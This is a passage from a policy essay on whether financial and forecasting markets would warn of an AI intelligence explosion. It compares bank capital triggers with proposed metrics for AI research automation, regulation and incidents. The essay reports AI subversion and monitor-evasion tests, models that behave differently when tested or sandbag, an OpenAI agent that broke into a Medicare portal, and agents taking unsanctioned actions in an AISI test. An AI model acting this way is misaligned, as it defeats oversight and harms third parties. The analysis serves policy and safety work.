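Other explanations depend on who owns what. AI might enrich shareholders while threatening the wages of more cautious people who keep their savings in bonds, leading them to save more. Or wealthy shareholders might save most of their gains, some of it in government bonds. In either case, yields could fall even though investors expected the whole economy to grow faster.

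The economists Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron propose another explanation in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. When growth speeds up, the American government collects much more tax but its spending hardly changes, so its debt becomes safer and investors accept a lower yield. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year would add $1.3 trillion, or about 4%, to the value of the debt and lower yields by about 70 basis points, though elsewhere in the post they put the fall at 101 basis points. Using the lower figure, only about 0.01 percentage points of extra growth a year would explain the 9-basis-point fall that Andrews and Farboodi's earlier version reported around the releases.

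However, Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of insurance against an American default, which should have fallen if American debt had become safer. Congress might also give the extra revenue away in tax cuts, as Kung and colleagues say it did in 2001 and 2003.

So the same fall in yields could mean that investors have become either more or less optimistic about AI. *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates*, by the asset manager PIMCO, suggests that investors lowered their estimates of the long-run interest rate around large AI releases, and it finds no consistent evidence that AI news has raised rates. An official would have to settle this disagreement before using yields to judge whether an intelligence explosion was approaching.

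### The fall in AI shares on 5 November 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The same day, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, its largest one-day drop since April 2025. From these two facts alone, someone could easily conclude that investors had panicked about an intelligence explosion.

The reports from that day give other reasons. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) attributes the fall mainly to the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, which made investors fear delays to data centres. Investors were already worried about higher borrowing costs and whether spending on AI would pay off. Compton's *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns* (2026) and CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid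 AI risks* (2026) also link the fall to the election.

The shared date is no reason to think METR's estimate caused the fall in AI shares. The shares had started falling the day before, and *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (Scripps News, 2026) went online at 1:11 p.m. in New York, about two hours before *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026).

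The differences between companies support the explanation based on data centres. Shares in the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia fell 17% and 9%, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 10%. Amazon and Alphabet, which have large businesses outside AI, each fell only 2.2%. A sudden fear of extinction should have hurt all of these companies, since extinction would end all their profits.

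The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default is much closer to a traditional crisis signal. For five years of coverage, it rose to a record 1,268 basis points, so insuring $10 million of the debt would have cost almost $1.3 million a year. This is a clear warning to CoreWeave's lenders, but it provides very little evidence about whether AI research is dangerous.

The danger from AI may have fallen along with share prices. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity they expected America to add in 2028. If a shortage of computing power slows AI research, governments will have more time to prepare.

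### Why AI shares can rise with the danger

Shares in a hypothetical AI developer are worth $100 if its research stalls. If the research succeeds, there is an 80% chance that they will be worth $1,000 and a 20% chance that everyone will die. The shares are then worth $800 on average, so news of success raises their price eightfold despite the risk of extinction. Shareholders can lose only their own money and lives, and the price leaves out what everyone else stands to lose.

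AI success can also lower share prices if it raises interest rates. Suppose a company will pay its shareholders $100 in twenty years. At an interest rate of 3%, that payment is worth about $55 today. If AI triples the payment to $300 but raises the interest rate to 10%, it is worth only about $45. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) adds that companies whose products AI could replace should lose value, while owners of the AI and businesses that complement it should gain.

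| What investors come to expect | Long-term real interest rate | Shares of an AI developer | Shares of a company that AI could replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much faster growth | Up | Up, unless higher interest rates outweigh higher profits | Down |
| Extinction | Up | Down | Down |
| Disappointing AI | Little change | Down | Up |

A fall in a developer's share price could therefore mean that its AI is about to fail or about to kill everyone. Interest rates would help to distinguish these cases if they responded as the simple theory predicts, but around model releases they have tended to do the opposite. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in the S&P 500 or in Nvidia's shares, even for the releases that brought the Metaculus forecast forward. Investors may still have reacted to the releases, since hopes of higher profits and fears of higher interest rates could have cancelled out.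 Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* reports that a 2026 version of Chow and colleagues' paper likewise predicts a large effect on interest rates but an ambiguous one on the extra return that investors demand from shares.

Share prices can also respond to a good story. In February 2026 an essay written as if from June 2028 described AI destroying office jobs and, with them, consumer spending. It spread widely, and the stock market fell at about the same time, though the connection is disputed. Halperin doubted the essay's economics. If investors did react to it, an official watching share prices would have seen a warning based on no new evidence about AI research.

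### Newly listed companies and secret research

Anthropic had no public share price until its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, two weeks after METR published its estimate. The company raised $81.3 billion, more than the previous record of $75 billion, which SpaceX had set in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). The first trade was at $111.50, 34% above the offer price of $83 (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

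Investors could have read METR's assessment by then, and some may have paid more because of it. But newly listed shares often jump on their first day because the company and its banks set the offer price low, so nobody can estimate the speed of research from the 34% jump.

Investors can also buy shares in SpaceX, which has its own AI division, and in Google's parent company, Alphabet. SpaceX's share price depends heavily on rockets and Alphabet's on advertising, so Anthropic's shares are a more direct bet on AI. Even so, Anthropic's shares could rise because of a research breakthrough, a large new customer or a rival's mistake.

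A share price can reflect secret research only if someone who knows about it trades or tells someone else who trades. Securities law generally forbids employees to trade on important unpublished information about their own company. Some information leaks anyway, which may be why bond yields began to fall before model releases. But a company shows outside testers a model because it is about to release it, and has no similar reason to show them a system it uses only to speed up its own research. Share prices were a poor guide to the bank runs of March 2023, even though banks publish standard accounts every quarter.

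A stock market listing could also help less directly, because investors can sue a company that misleads them about an important risk. Anthropic warned in its October prospectus that it might soon reach its threshold for dramatic acceleration, whereas in its public risk report in August it had estimated the speed-up at less than twofold. Two more months of progress may explain the change in wording. But if legal liability contributed, the documents that listed companies must publish may prove more useful than their share prices as evidence of AI progress.

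Investors who expect a catastrophe also have little reason to bet on it. Someone who expects extinction in 2035 can sell long-term bonds now, but will profit only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend the money. If the evidence stays ambiguous until the end, as Yudkowsky expects, the bet never pays. An investor might reasonably ignore the risk and plan for the future in which they survive.

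### What forecasting markets add

Traders in a forecasting market buy and sell contracts that pay, for example, one dollar if a particular event happens by a particular date. If traders ignore interest and fees, a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. These contracts avoid the main problem with shares because each price depends on one specified event. A rise in the price of "AI will do 90% of a leading developer's research by 2028" means that traders think this has become more likely, whereas the developer's share price could rise because it had found a new customer.

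Prediction markets can also pick up leaks quickly. In August 2025, traders were betting on which week OpenAI would release GPT-5. Björkegren notes that the price began to rise on 3 August, four days before the release. That question was easy to settle, and the answer was only days away.

Metaculus has questions that relate much more directly to an intelligence explosion, but its users make forecasts rather than bets, so Andrews and Farboodi expect it to respond more slowly than financial markets. Its popular questions are also not always the most useful. More than 1,900 people have forecast the date of the first general AI system. By June 2026, only 344 had forecast how many months would pass between a weaker form of general AI and superintelligence, which matters more to an emergency planner. On another popular question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the forecast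 has stayed above 95% since autumn 2023, so it can barely rise further however fast AI research becomes.

Real money would not necessarily fix this. Suppose a contract on the 2040 question cost 95 cents, and a trader was certain of winning but had to wait 14 years for the dollar. The trader would earn about 0.4% a year, less than a government bond pays, so a wrong price could persist for years. A contract on extinction would be even less informative, because nobody could collect the winnings. Its price would stay near zero whether the risk was 1% or 50%.

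Contracts on earlier events, such as how much of a company's research AI will do next year, can still pay out. But someone has to publish the actual outcome to settle the contract, and for AI research that is usually the company itself. If a government promised to intervene when the contract's price reached a certain level, traders would also have to predict the intervention. Bond and colleagues describe this feedback problem for banks.

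## Indicators and thresholds proposed in place of market signals

If no price gives a usable warning, a government can choose an indicator and commit in advance to act when it reaches a set level. The United States did this for banks after the thrift crisis, in which regulators had let hundreds of insolvent lenders stay open for years. Congress enacted the rules, known as prompt corrective action, on 19 December 1991, according to the U.S. Code's *Prompt corrective action* (2004). The rules restrict a bank more tightly as its capital falls, whether or not depositors are worried.

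### How the trigger for banks works

The rules sort banks into five categories using several ratios. The simplest divides a bank's capital by its total assets. The hypothetical bank with $100 million of deposits and $10 million of shareholders' money starts with a ratio of about 9%. The table takes its thresholds and duties from the FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022) and shows how much the bank would have to lose to enter each category.

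| Category | Capital as a share of assets | Losses at which the bank enters it | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | none | No dividends that would leave the bank undercapitalised |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | $4.7 million | Limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | 3% to 4% | $5.8 million | No dividends, limits on growth, and a plan within 45 days to restore capital |
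| Significantly undercapitalised | below 3% | $6.9 million | Limits on executives' pay and at least one further measure, such as a forced sale of new shares |
| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less | $8.0 million | No unusual transactions without approval, and closure, generally within 90 days |

When the bank reaches the bottom category, its assets are still worth about $2 million more than it owes, so closing it promptly should cost depositors and their insurer nothing. Two of the rules block tactics that insolvent thrifts had used. Regulators normally cap the interest rates that a significantly undercapitalised bank can offer depositors, and a critically undercapitalised bank needs permission to materially change its accounting methods.

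Congress left some of the numbers to regulators. The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* defines a significantly undercapitalised bank only as one "significantly below the required minimum level", and regulators chose the 3% threshold. A law on AI could likewise specify the duties now and let an agency set the levels as measurement improves.

The rules worked poorly after 2008. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that they had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund. Every bank that went through the process because of low capital and then failed had cost the fund money. These losses were similar, as a share of the banks' assets, to those at failed banks that had not gone through the process.

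Capital ratios are late indicators because they fall only when a bank records its losses. Suppose the hypothetical bank will never recover $12 million of its loans but has recorded a loss of only $3 million. It reports a ratio of 6.5% and counts as well capitalised, although it owes $2 million more than its assets are worth. Most of the banks in the auditors' study were on regulators' watch lists before the rules applied to them, so examiners had often seen trouble sooner. The auditors recommended that regulators consider adding earlier triggers.

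Silicon Valley Bank never set off the trigger. It was well capitalised on paper when the run began because its capital ratios left out about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity.

Regulators who distrust a bank's ratio can downgrade the bank by one category for unsafe practices, though not into the bottom category. According to the FDIC, the bank normally has 14 days to reply and can ask for a hearing, which should start within 30 days. The decision can take up to 60 days after the hearing record closes. Regulators can therefore use their judgement to correct for a misleading ratio, but this may take more than three months.

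### Proposed measures of AI research automation

AI has no accepted equivalent of a capital ratio. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, most of which AI companies would have to collect themselves. The table describes seven of these metrics.

| Metric | How to collect it | Who would do it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share of research spending | Divide spending on computing power by all research spending | The company, from existing accounts | Rises when chips become more expensive |
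| Researchers' time | Use software to sort on-screen work into types, such as writing code or checking AI's output | The company, perhaps with software from outside groups | Invades privacy and misses thinking done away from the screen |
| AI subversion incidents | Log each attempt by an AI system to sabotage real research or hide misbehaviour | The company, with confidential reports to government | AI systems may evade detection |
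| Use of computing power | Label each job as training, experiments, internal AI agents or service to customers | The company; outsiders can make rough estimates | Companies may label the same job differently |
| AI's role in major decisions | Survey staff whenever they approve something like a large training run | The company, with confidential reports to government | Staff may understate AI's part |
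| Oversight tests | Tell an AI system to sabotage research in a copy of the company's systems, and count how often monitors catch it | The company | Doesn't show whether AI would try this unprompted |
| Efficiency gains | Compare how much computing power different years' models need for the same score | The company or outside researchers | Doesn't show whether AI caused the gain |

The capital share is probably the easiest of these to audit, but it is hard to interpret. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on researchers and $3 billion on computing power for research, for a capital share of 75%. If it triples its use of AI agents and experiments without hiring anyone, the share rises to 90%. If the price of chips doubles and nothing else changes, the share rises to 86%. An official who saw only the percentage could easily mistake higher chip prices for automation.

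A more detailed breakdown would be much more useful. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the full version of GovAI's white paper (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), explains how spending data could help estimate the returns to research effort, *r*. This is roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort put into it doubles. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Central estimates from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed it down, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

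These estimates are very uncertain. To improve them, researchers need to know how companies divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Spending data could give warning of an explosion before it begins, whereas many of the 14 metrics only measure automation that has already happened. Chan, Padarath and colleagues acknowledge that by the time such metrics look worrying, there may be much less time to intervene.

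Toner and colleagues looked for earlier signs by ranking research tasks in four levels, from engineering at the bottom through running experiments and proposing ideas to setting strategy at the top. How quickly AI progresses through the lower levels gives some evidence about when it will reach the top. But in January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and thought much of the data on them might arrive only shortly before full automation. They rated three indicators as both feasible and especially valuable: the length of tasks AI can complete, the pace of research progress, and researchers' own impressions. Hiring figures could come too late, because a company might sideline its researchers before laying any off.

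The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also considered what evidence would help governments and the public follow automation. Its *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, warns that faster research could outpace people's ability to measure capabilities and test safeguards. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, so an indicator that needs a similar investigation could become less useful as the danger rises.

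### Auditors and a speed limit

Chan, Winter and colleagues want standardised reports to go to governments and outside auditors. They also suggest that the law could require independent evaluators to test AI systems before a company uses them internally, or require some companies to have auditors on site. They cite as precedents the inspectors who work at American nuclear plants and the federal supervisors of national banks. Auditors with a legal right of entry could stay even if a company disliked their findings, unlike METR's staff at Anthropic, who are there by agreement.

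The paper also proposes what GovAI calls a speed limit, a cap on how much capabilities may increase in a given period. Choosing a unit for this limit is difficult. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks AI can complete grows about tenfold a year. A limit of fourfold a year would require companies to slow down now, while a limit of a hundredfold would let them go twice as fast as today. Nobody knows how capable a model is until they have trained and tested it, so a regulator would have to enforce the limit by restricting the use of finished models or by limiting something companies can count beforehand, such as computing power.

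The restriction would have to cover internal use, because that is where a model helps to build its successor. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest agreeing with data-centre operators in advance on how to pause particular research jobs. Pausing jobs would be less disruptive than switching off a whole data centre, but it would require knowing which jobs were research.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, takes a more cautious approach. In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to pace automated AI development. IFP responded by suggesting that pacing should mean moving researchers and computing power out of the most dangerous automated research and into safety work, defences and wider use of existing AI. Under this approach, capabilities could still improve much faster than they do today.

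IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models, to write guidelines with risk thresholds and a planned response to each. It also wants CAISI to receive at least $84 million a year and be allowed to place staff inside AI companies. But IFP does not ask the government or companies to commit to following the guidelines. Crossing a threshold would prompt them to consider moving resources, so it would not be a trigger like a 2% capital ratio. Writing the guidelines could still save time, because officials would have planned the response before they needed it.

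### Bills before Congress

Several bills in the US Congress would give officials more information about AI research, though none had become law by early December 2026. According to IFP, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours and to submit periodic confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

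The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, covers acceleration more directly than the FRONTIER Act or the state laws already passed. It would require companies to report an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. But the bill gives no number, and depending on how officials read "materially" and "unprompted", some companies might have to report every new model. Officials would then learn very little from a report about whether that model was different from the others.

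*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the three main proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That approval might come too late if the company is already using the model to do research.

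The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to the proposals for auditors and a speed limit. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, or in July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. By then, at METR's latest doubling time, AI would be able to complete tasks 32 times as long. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates research projects lasting months by mid-2028, so the measures might start at about the time officials most needed them already in place.

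### Comparing the proposals

The table gives a rough judgement of how well each proposal meets the five properties that lead people to act on a warning sign. It assumes that people carry out each proposal competently.

| Proposal | Timeliness | Verifiability | Publicity | Interpretability | Forcing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ratios for banks, for comparison | Poor | Fair | Good | Good | Good |
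| Benchmarks of AI research tasks | Good | Good | Good | Fair | None |
| Capital share of research spending | Fair | Good | Fair | Poor | None |
| AI subversion incidents | Fair | Poor | Poor | Fair | None |
| Auditors inside companies | Good | Good | Poor | Fair | None |
| Guidelines with thresholds | Fair | Fair | Good | Good | Weak |
| Legal limit on capability growth | Fair | Fair | Good | Good | Good |

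Benchmarks are timely because AI systems can usually do a task before companies rely on them for it. Outsiders can also run the tests if they have access to the model. But good scores may not carry over to real research, which has vaguer goals and takes longer. Auditors can see much more than a benchmark shows, but they may have to keep most of it secret.

The last column depends on what officials must do with the measurement. Congress created a deadline for banks by requiring action within 45 or 90 days, and it could attach one to a measure of AI capabilities. Such a deadline is weaker than the one a bank run creates, because the FDIC can delay closing a critically undercapitalised bank if it decides that waiting is best for the insurance fund. In a run, a bank with no cash can't pay its depositors, whatever the FDIC decides.

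Making more information public might also reduce how much companies share with the government. Some participants in Toner and colleagues' workshop who had worked in government had found companies quite willing to share information informally, but strict disclosure laws could lead companies' lawyers to take control of what staff tell officials. Toner and colleagues suggest giving detailed reports to the government and more general ones to the public. IFP would legally require disclosure only of information about managing risk, and would try to persuade companies to publish more about the science of AI. It argues that most leading developers probably know the general technical findings already, so publishing them would give little away. This argument is less convincing for METR's redacted evidence, which Anthropic believes could help its competitors.

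### When companies have a reason to change the numbers

A company has a much stronger reason to distort a measurement if a high reading can stop its research than if nobody acts on the result. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation because they fear government intervention.

A company might not need to lie outright to make these indicators look better. It could lower its reported capital share by recording some computing costs as product development. It could reduce AI's apparent role in decisions by having a researcher sign off on every choice an AI system had made. It could also stop improving its monitoring, and so find fewer subversion incidents. This last is particularly worrying because a company that monitored carefully would look more dangerous than a negligent one.

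Advanced AI models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so their scores may be misleading even if the company is honest. A speed limit would also give developers a reason to train models that do badly only on the official test.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that outside organisations check companies' results or run the staff surveys with a standard method. They also recommend using several metrics together, since one can make up for another's weaknesses. Using several metrics might also expose some false figures. If a company relabelled its internal AI agents as a service to customers, for example, its records would show a large increase in customer use with no matching revenue. These measures are good safeguards against false accounting, but are less effective against a company that actually changes its behaviour to keep one number low, since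 its records would be accurate.

Regulators can change the numbers too, as the thrifts' supervisor did when it loosened its accounting rules. An agency that wanted to avoid confronting a leading AI company could adopt a harder benchmark or a more favourable reference period. This would be easier to notice if the agency published its method in advance and explained every change to it. Chan, Winter and colleagues raise the opposite danger, that a government could use badly designed powers to slow every company except its favourite.

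### Where to set the threshold

Experts agree more about collecting information than about acting on it. Field found that almost all of the 25 AI researchers he interviewed favoured transparency measures but were split on regulatory "red lines".

The leading companies have also chosen different thresholds. Anthropic's early-warning threshold concerns how fast AI progress is accelerating. OpenAI's, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe it, is whether a model helps researchers, compared with 2024, as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind's is whether models could significantly accelerate AI development. A company could easily cross one of these thresholds without crossing another.

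IFP hopes that concrete thresholds would make compromise easier. Someone who expects AI progress to level off should not mind a strict rule that applies only if research becomes five times as fast, because they don't expect that to happen. Someone who expects an explosion gets a rule that will be ready when it happens. This could work for a high threshold, but the two sides would still have to agree on how to tell when research had reached it. IFP notes that in August 2026 Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested that progress had sped up, while independent benchmarking by Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration. Whether a trigger went off would therefore have depended on which benchmarking it used.

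A high threshold also leaves less time to respond. By the earlier arithmetic, raising AI's share of a company's research work from 95% to 99% could increase the pace of research from 20 to 100 times its old level. That four-point difference would be well within the error of most surveys, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that automating the last bottleneck could transform the pace of research while barely changing the metrics.

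A low threshold produces false alarms. Suppose a government must act when research is twice as fast as before, and the true speedup is 1.7 times. If each quarterly estimate has a standard error of 0.3 and the errors are independent, any one estimate has a 16% chance of reaching two. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 50%. Requiring two high readings in a row reduces this to about 7%, but delays the response to a real emergency by at least three months. This rule also helps much less if the same mistake in method affects every estimate.

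Both problems are easier to manage if the first response is mild. The bank rules start by stopping dividends and end with closure, and an AI law could start with extra auditors and end with a halt. If failing to act is nine times as bad as a needless halt, the earlier formula justifies a halt above a 10% chance of an emergency. If moving some computing power into safety work is a tenth as disruptive as a halt and prevents a third of the loss, it is justified above about a 3% chance. This is the strongest argument for IFP's version of pacing, but it depends on the milder measure preventing a substantial part of the harm, which nobody has yet tested.

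## Would the lack of market signals slow an AI emergency response?

A government could set a good threshold for AI research and still respond late, because someone has to notice that research has crossed it, check the evidence, persuade others and carry out a plan. An emergency response has roughly five stages. The table shows what each would involve if AI research suddenly sped up, and how much a bank run or a falling price shortens it in a financial crisis.

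| Stage | What it involves for AI research | Help from a market signal in a financial crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices that research has sped up | Large, because people outside the firm can see a price or a queue |
| Verification | Someone outside the company checks the evidence | Large for a run, since officials can count withdrawals; smaller for a price |
| Agreement | The people who could block a response accept that one is needed | Large on whether there is an emergency, small on its cause |
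| Decision | A minister, regulator or legislature chooses a measure | Large if waiting will hurt them by a near date |
| Execution | Officials and companies carry out the measure | Almost none |

Suppose the five stages take one, three, four, one and six months, or 15 months in all. These figures are invented, though METR's assessment of Anthropic did take nearly three months. A signal as clear as a bank run might remove the first two stages and halve the third, reducing the total to nine months. If the government instead had its legal powers and plans ready, execution might take one month rather than six, reducing the total to ten. With both, the response would take four months. The American authorities had both in March 2023 and responded within a weekend.

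### What waiting costs

If Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, each month of waiting allows about two months of progress at the old rate. During METR's 11-week assessment, Anthropic would then have made about 22 weeks of such progress, or between 14 and 33 weeks across the range of speedups METR considers plausible.

A delay allows more progress if the pace of research keeps rising. Suppose research starts at twice the old pace and then doubles in speed every six months. The first month would bring as much progress as 2.1 months at the old pace, and the twelfth as much as 7.6. The whole year would bring 52 months' worth, compared with 24 if the pace stayed constant. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. If that happened, a response that took 15 months would come too late.

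Much of this progress would be useful, but the danger is that safeguards fall behind it. If a safety team needs six months to develop a way of monitoring a model, and progress is twice as fast as before, the newest models by then will be ahead of the original by the equivalent of a year of progress at the old pace.

### Why the missing signals would matter

The best evidence comes from cases where officials already knew the facts. Supervisors had recorded Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses for more than a year before its run, and American officials left hundreds of insolvent thrifts open for years when there was no run. Officials who watch AI research have less information than those supervisors had, and they face no equivalent of a run that would set a deadline.

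In a letter of 29 November 2026 to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, the British government's AI Security Institute (2026) warned that AI progress could now move extremely quickly. According to Self (2026), in *Burnham*, the institute's director and director of research wrote that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". This is a forecast, and they stressed their uncertainty about where AI is heading. But they are among the people best placed to warn ministers, so their doubt about getting clear evidence in time is good support for premises 2 and 4.

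Ambiguous evidence also makes waiting politically safer. To defend halting research at a company worth more than a trillion dollars, a minister would need to rely on evidence that METR cannot publish, but they could defend waiting by saying, truthfully, that experts disagreed. In a bank run, acting quickly is safer, because an official who waits until Monday will have to explain why depositors can't get their money.

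### Legal powers and ready plans

A sceptic could reply that governments would be slow even with a perfect signal, because they have so little legal power to act. When Burnham spoke about the danger on 30 November, he asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing, but did not order them to do anything, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). His government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require organisations to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, but that rule would not require a company to report that its research had become five times as fast.

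Anthropic's chief executive wants US law to go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes letting the government block a model's release, as well as its training or use inside a company, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Officials would have to follow a well-defined administrative process, to prevent arbitrary decisions. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) supports this power but thinks the current science of risk assessment makes disputed judgement calls unavoidable. Even under a strong law, a company could therefore cause delay by contesting ambiguous evidence at each step.

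Financial history partly supports both views. The FDIC closed failing savings banks without waiting for runs because it had the money. But the thrifts' regulator rarely used its powers, and Japan's government gained the power to nationalise banks only after a run. So a clear signal can help create missing powers, but a new law would help less with AI than with banks. A central bank can lend money the same night, while officials who want to pause AI research must first know which computing jobs are research and how to stop them.

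The sceptic's point does little to weaken the conclusion that an AI response would be slower than a bank rescue, since a lack of powers would also slow the response. It casts more doubt on the lack of market signals as the explanation. If execution would take six months regardless, an earlier warning would shorten the response but couldn't make it fast.

### Incidents as alarms

An incident might alert the public to a danger that no market price reveals. A breach in Australia tested this in 2026. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a web portal for statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)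 uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

| Date in 2026 | Days after the breach | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August, at the latest | 54 | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after a review covering billions of test and training runs |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | 84 | The agency's staff notice the email in an inbox for tips from the public |
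| 15 September | 88 | The agency confirms the weakness in the portal |
| About 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials find out |
| 24 September | 97 | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 97 days, because it took up to 54 days to find the breach and then at least 29 to report it. Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The agency verified the report in five days, including a weekend. It could do so partly because a security tester can check a flaw in a website by trying to exploit it, which is easier than checking a claim about the speed of AI research.

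The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the delay was utterly unacceptable but the effects were relatively minor, because the agent had accessed aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data (Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026)). The government set up a taskforce to examine whether the breach was illegal and whether the law was adequate. According to Information Age, the breach also strengthened the case for an AI safety law in 2027. The warning therefore came three months late and led mainly to reviews.

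Victims of a more harmful breach would probably have noticed it sooner. But an agent could also do serious damage that its victims might not notice, for instance by sabotaging safety research.

The AI Security Institute found a problem in its own tests much faster. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cybersecurity test. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published an account a week later. In 10 of 122 runs of one challenge, agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute was watching its own systems and could stop the test itself, which is a good argument for putting inspectors inside AI companies but a weaker one for relying on incidents to reach the public.

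Officials might act faster on a discovery that specialists can check than on a breach. Suppose an AI model found a flaw in the cryptography that protects payments and private messages. Mathematicians could check the proof, and organisations could switch to another system if one was ready. Officials might then respond within days without a visible disaster or a market fall, which would count against premise 4. By contrast, experts dispute what evidence that AI research is speeding up means, and governments have no agreed remedy.

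In late November, a cyberattack forced services offline at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. He responded quickly, ordering an urgent investigation and asking for a rapid review of every government department's cyber defences. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, advised people to open a second bank account in case of such attacks. These are reasonable precautions against cyberattacks, but none slows the research that makes AI better at carrying out such attacks. An incident may prompt officials to deal quickly with the harm they can see but do little about the accelerating AI research behind it.

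### What Burnham and Anthropic did in November

Burnham also responded directly to evidence about AI research. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute wrote in its letter that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". It also warned that no reliable evidence showed current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham had the letter published the next day and told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier.

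Burnham publicly accepted an uncertain warning within a day, which is a counterexample to the idea that leaders ignore AI until a market falls. The recent cyberattack may have made this easier for him.

His measures were much less urgent than his language. He created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for an international agreement on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and misuse prevention. He hopes to secure it during Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, whose leaders will meet in Manchester in November 2027. He acknowledged the world could not wait for that summit. At twice the old pace, the year until then would bring what used to be two years of progress. The institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

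Governments had made similar appeals before. In September several heads of state issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, and Brakel (2026) responded in *We must pressure AI companies* by urging immediate limits on using AI to improve itself. Amodei notes that the White House has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could speed up detection and verification of cross-border incidents, and Burnham's committee could speed up a later decision. But none of these measures was an emergency response, because none halted, slowed or contained the danger.

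Anthropic's actions came closer, although they were voluntary steps by a company, not government action. On 9 November it judged, though it was uncertain, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the company's own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. So a company can act on a forecast without waiting for clear evidence. However, Anthropic wrote the threshold, judged when it had met it and could decide what to do next.

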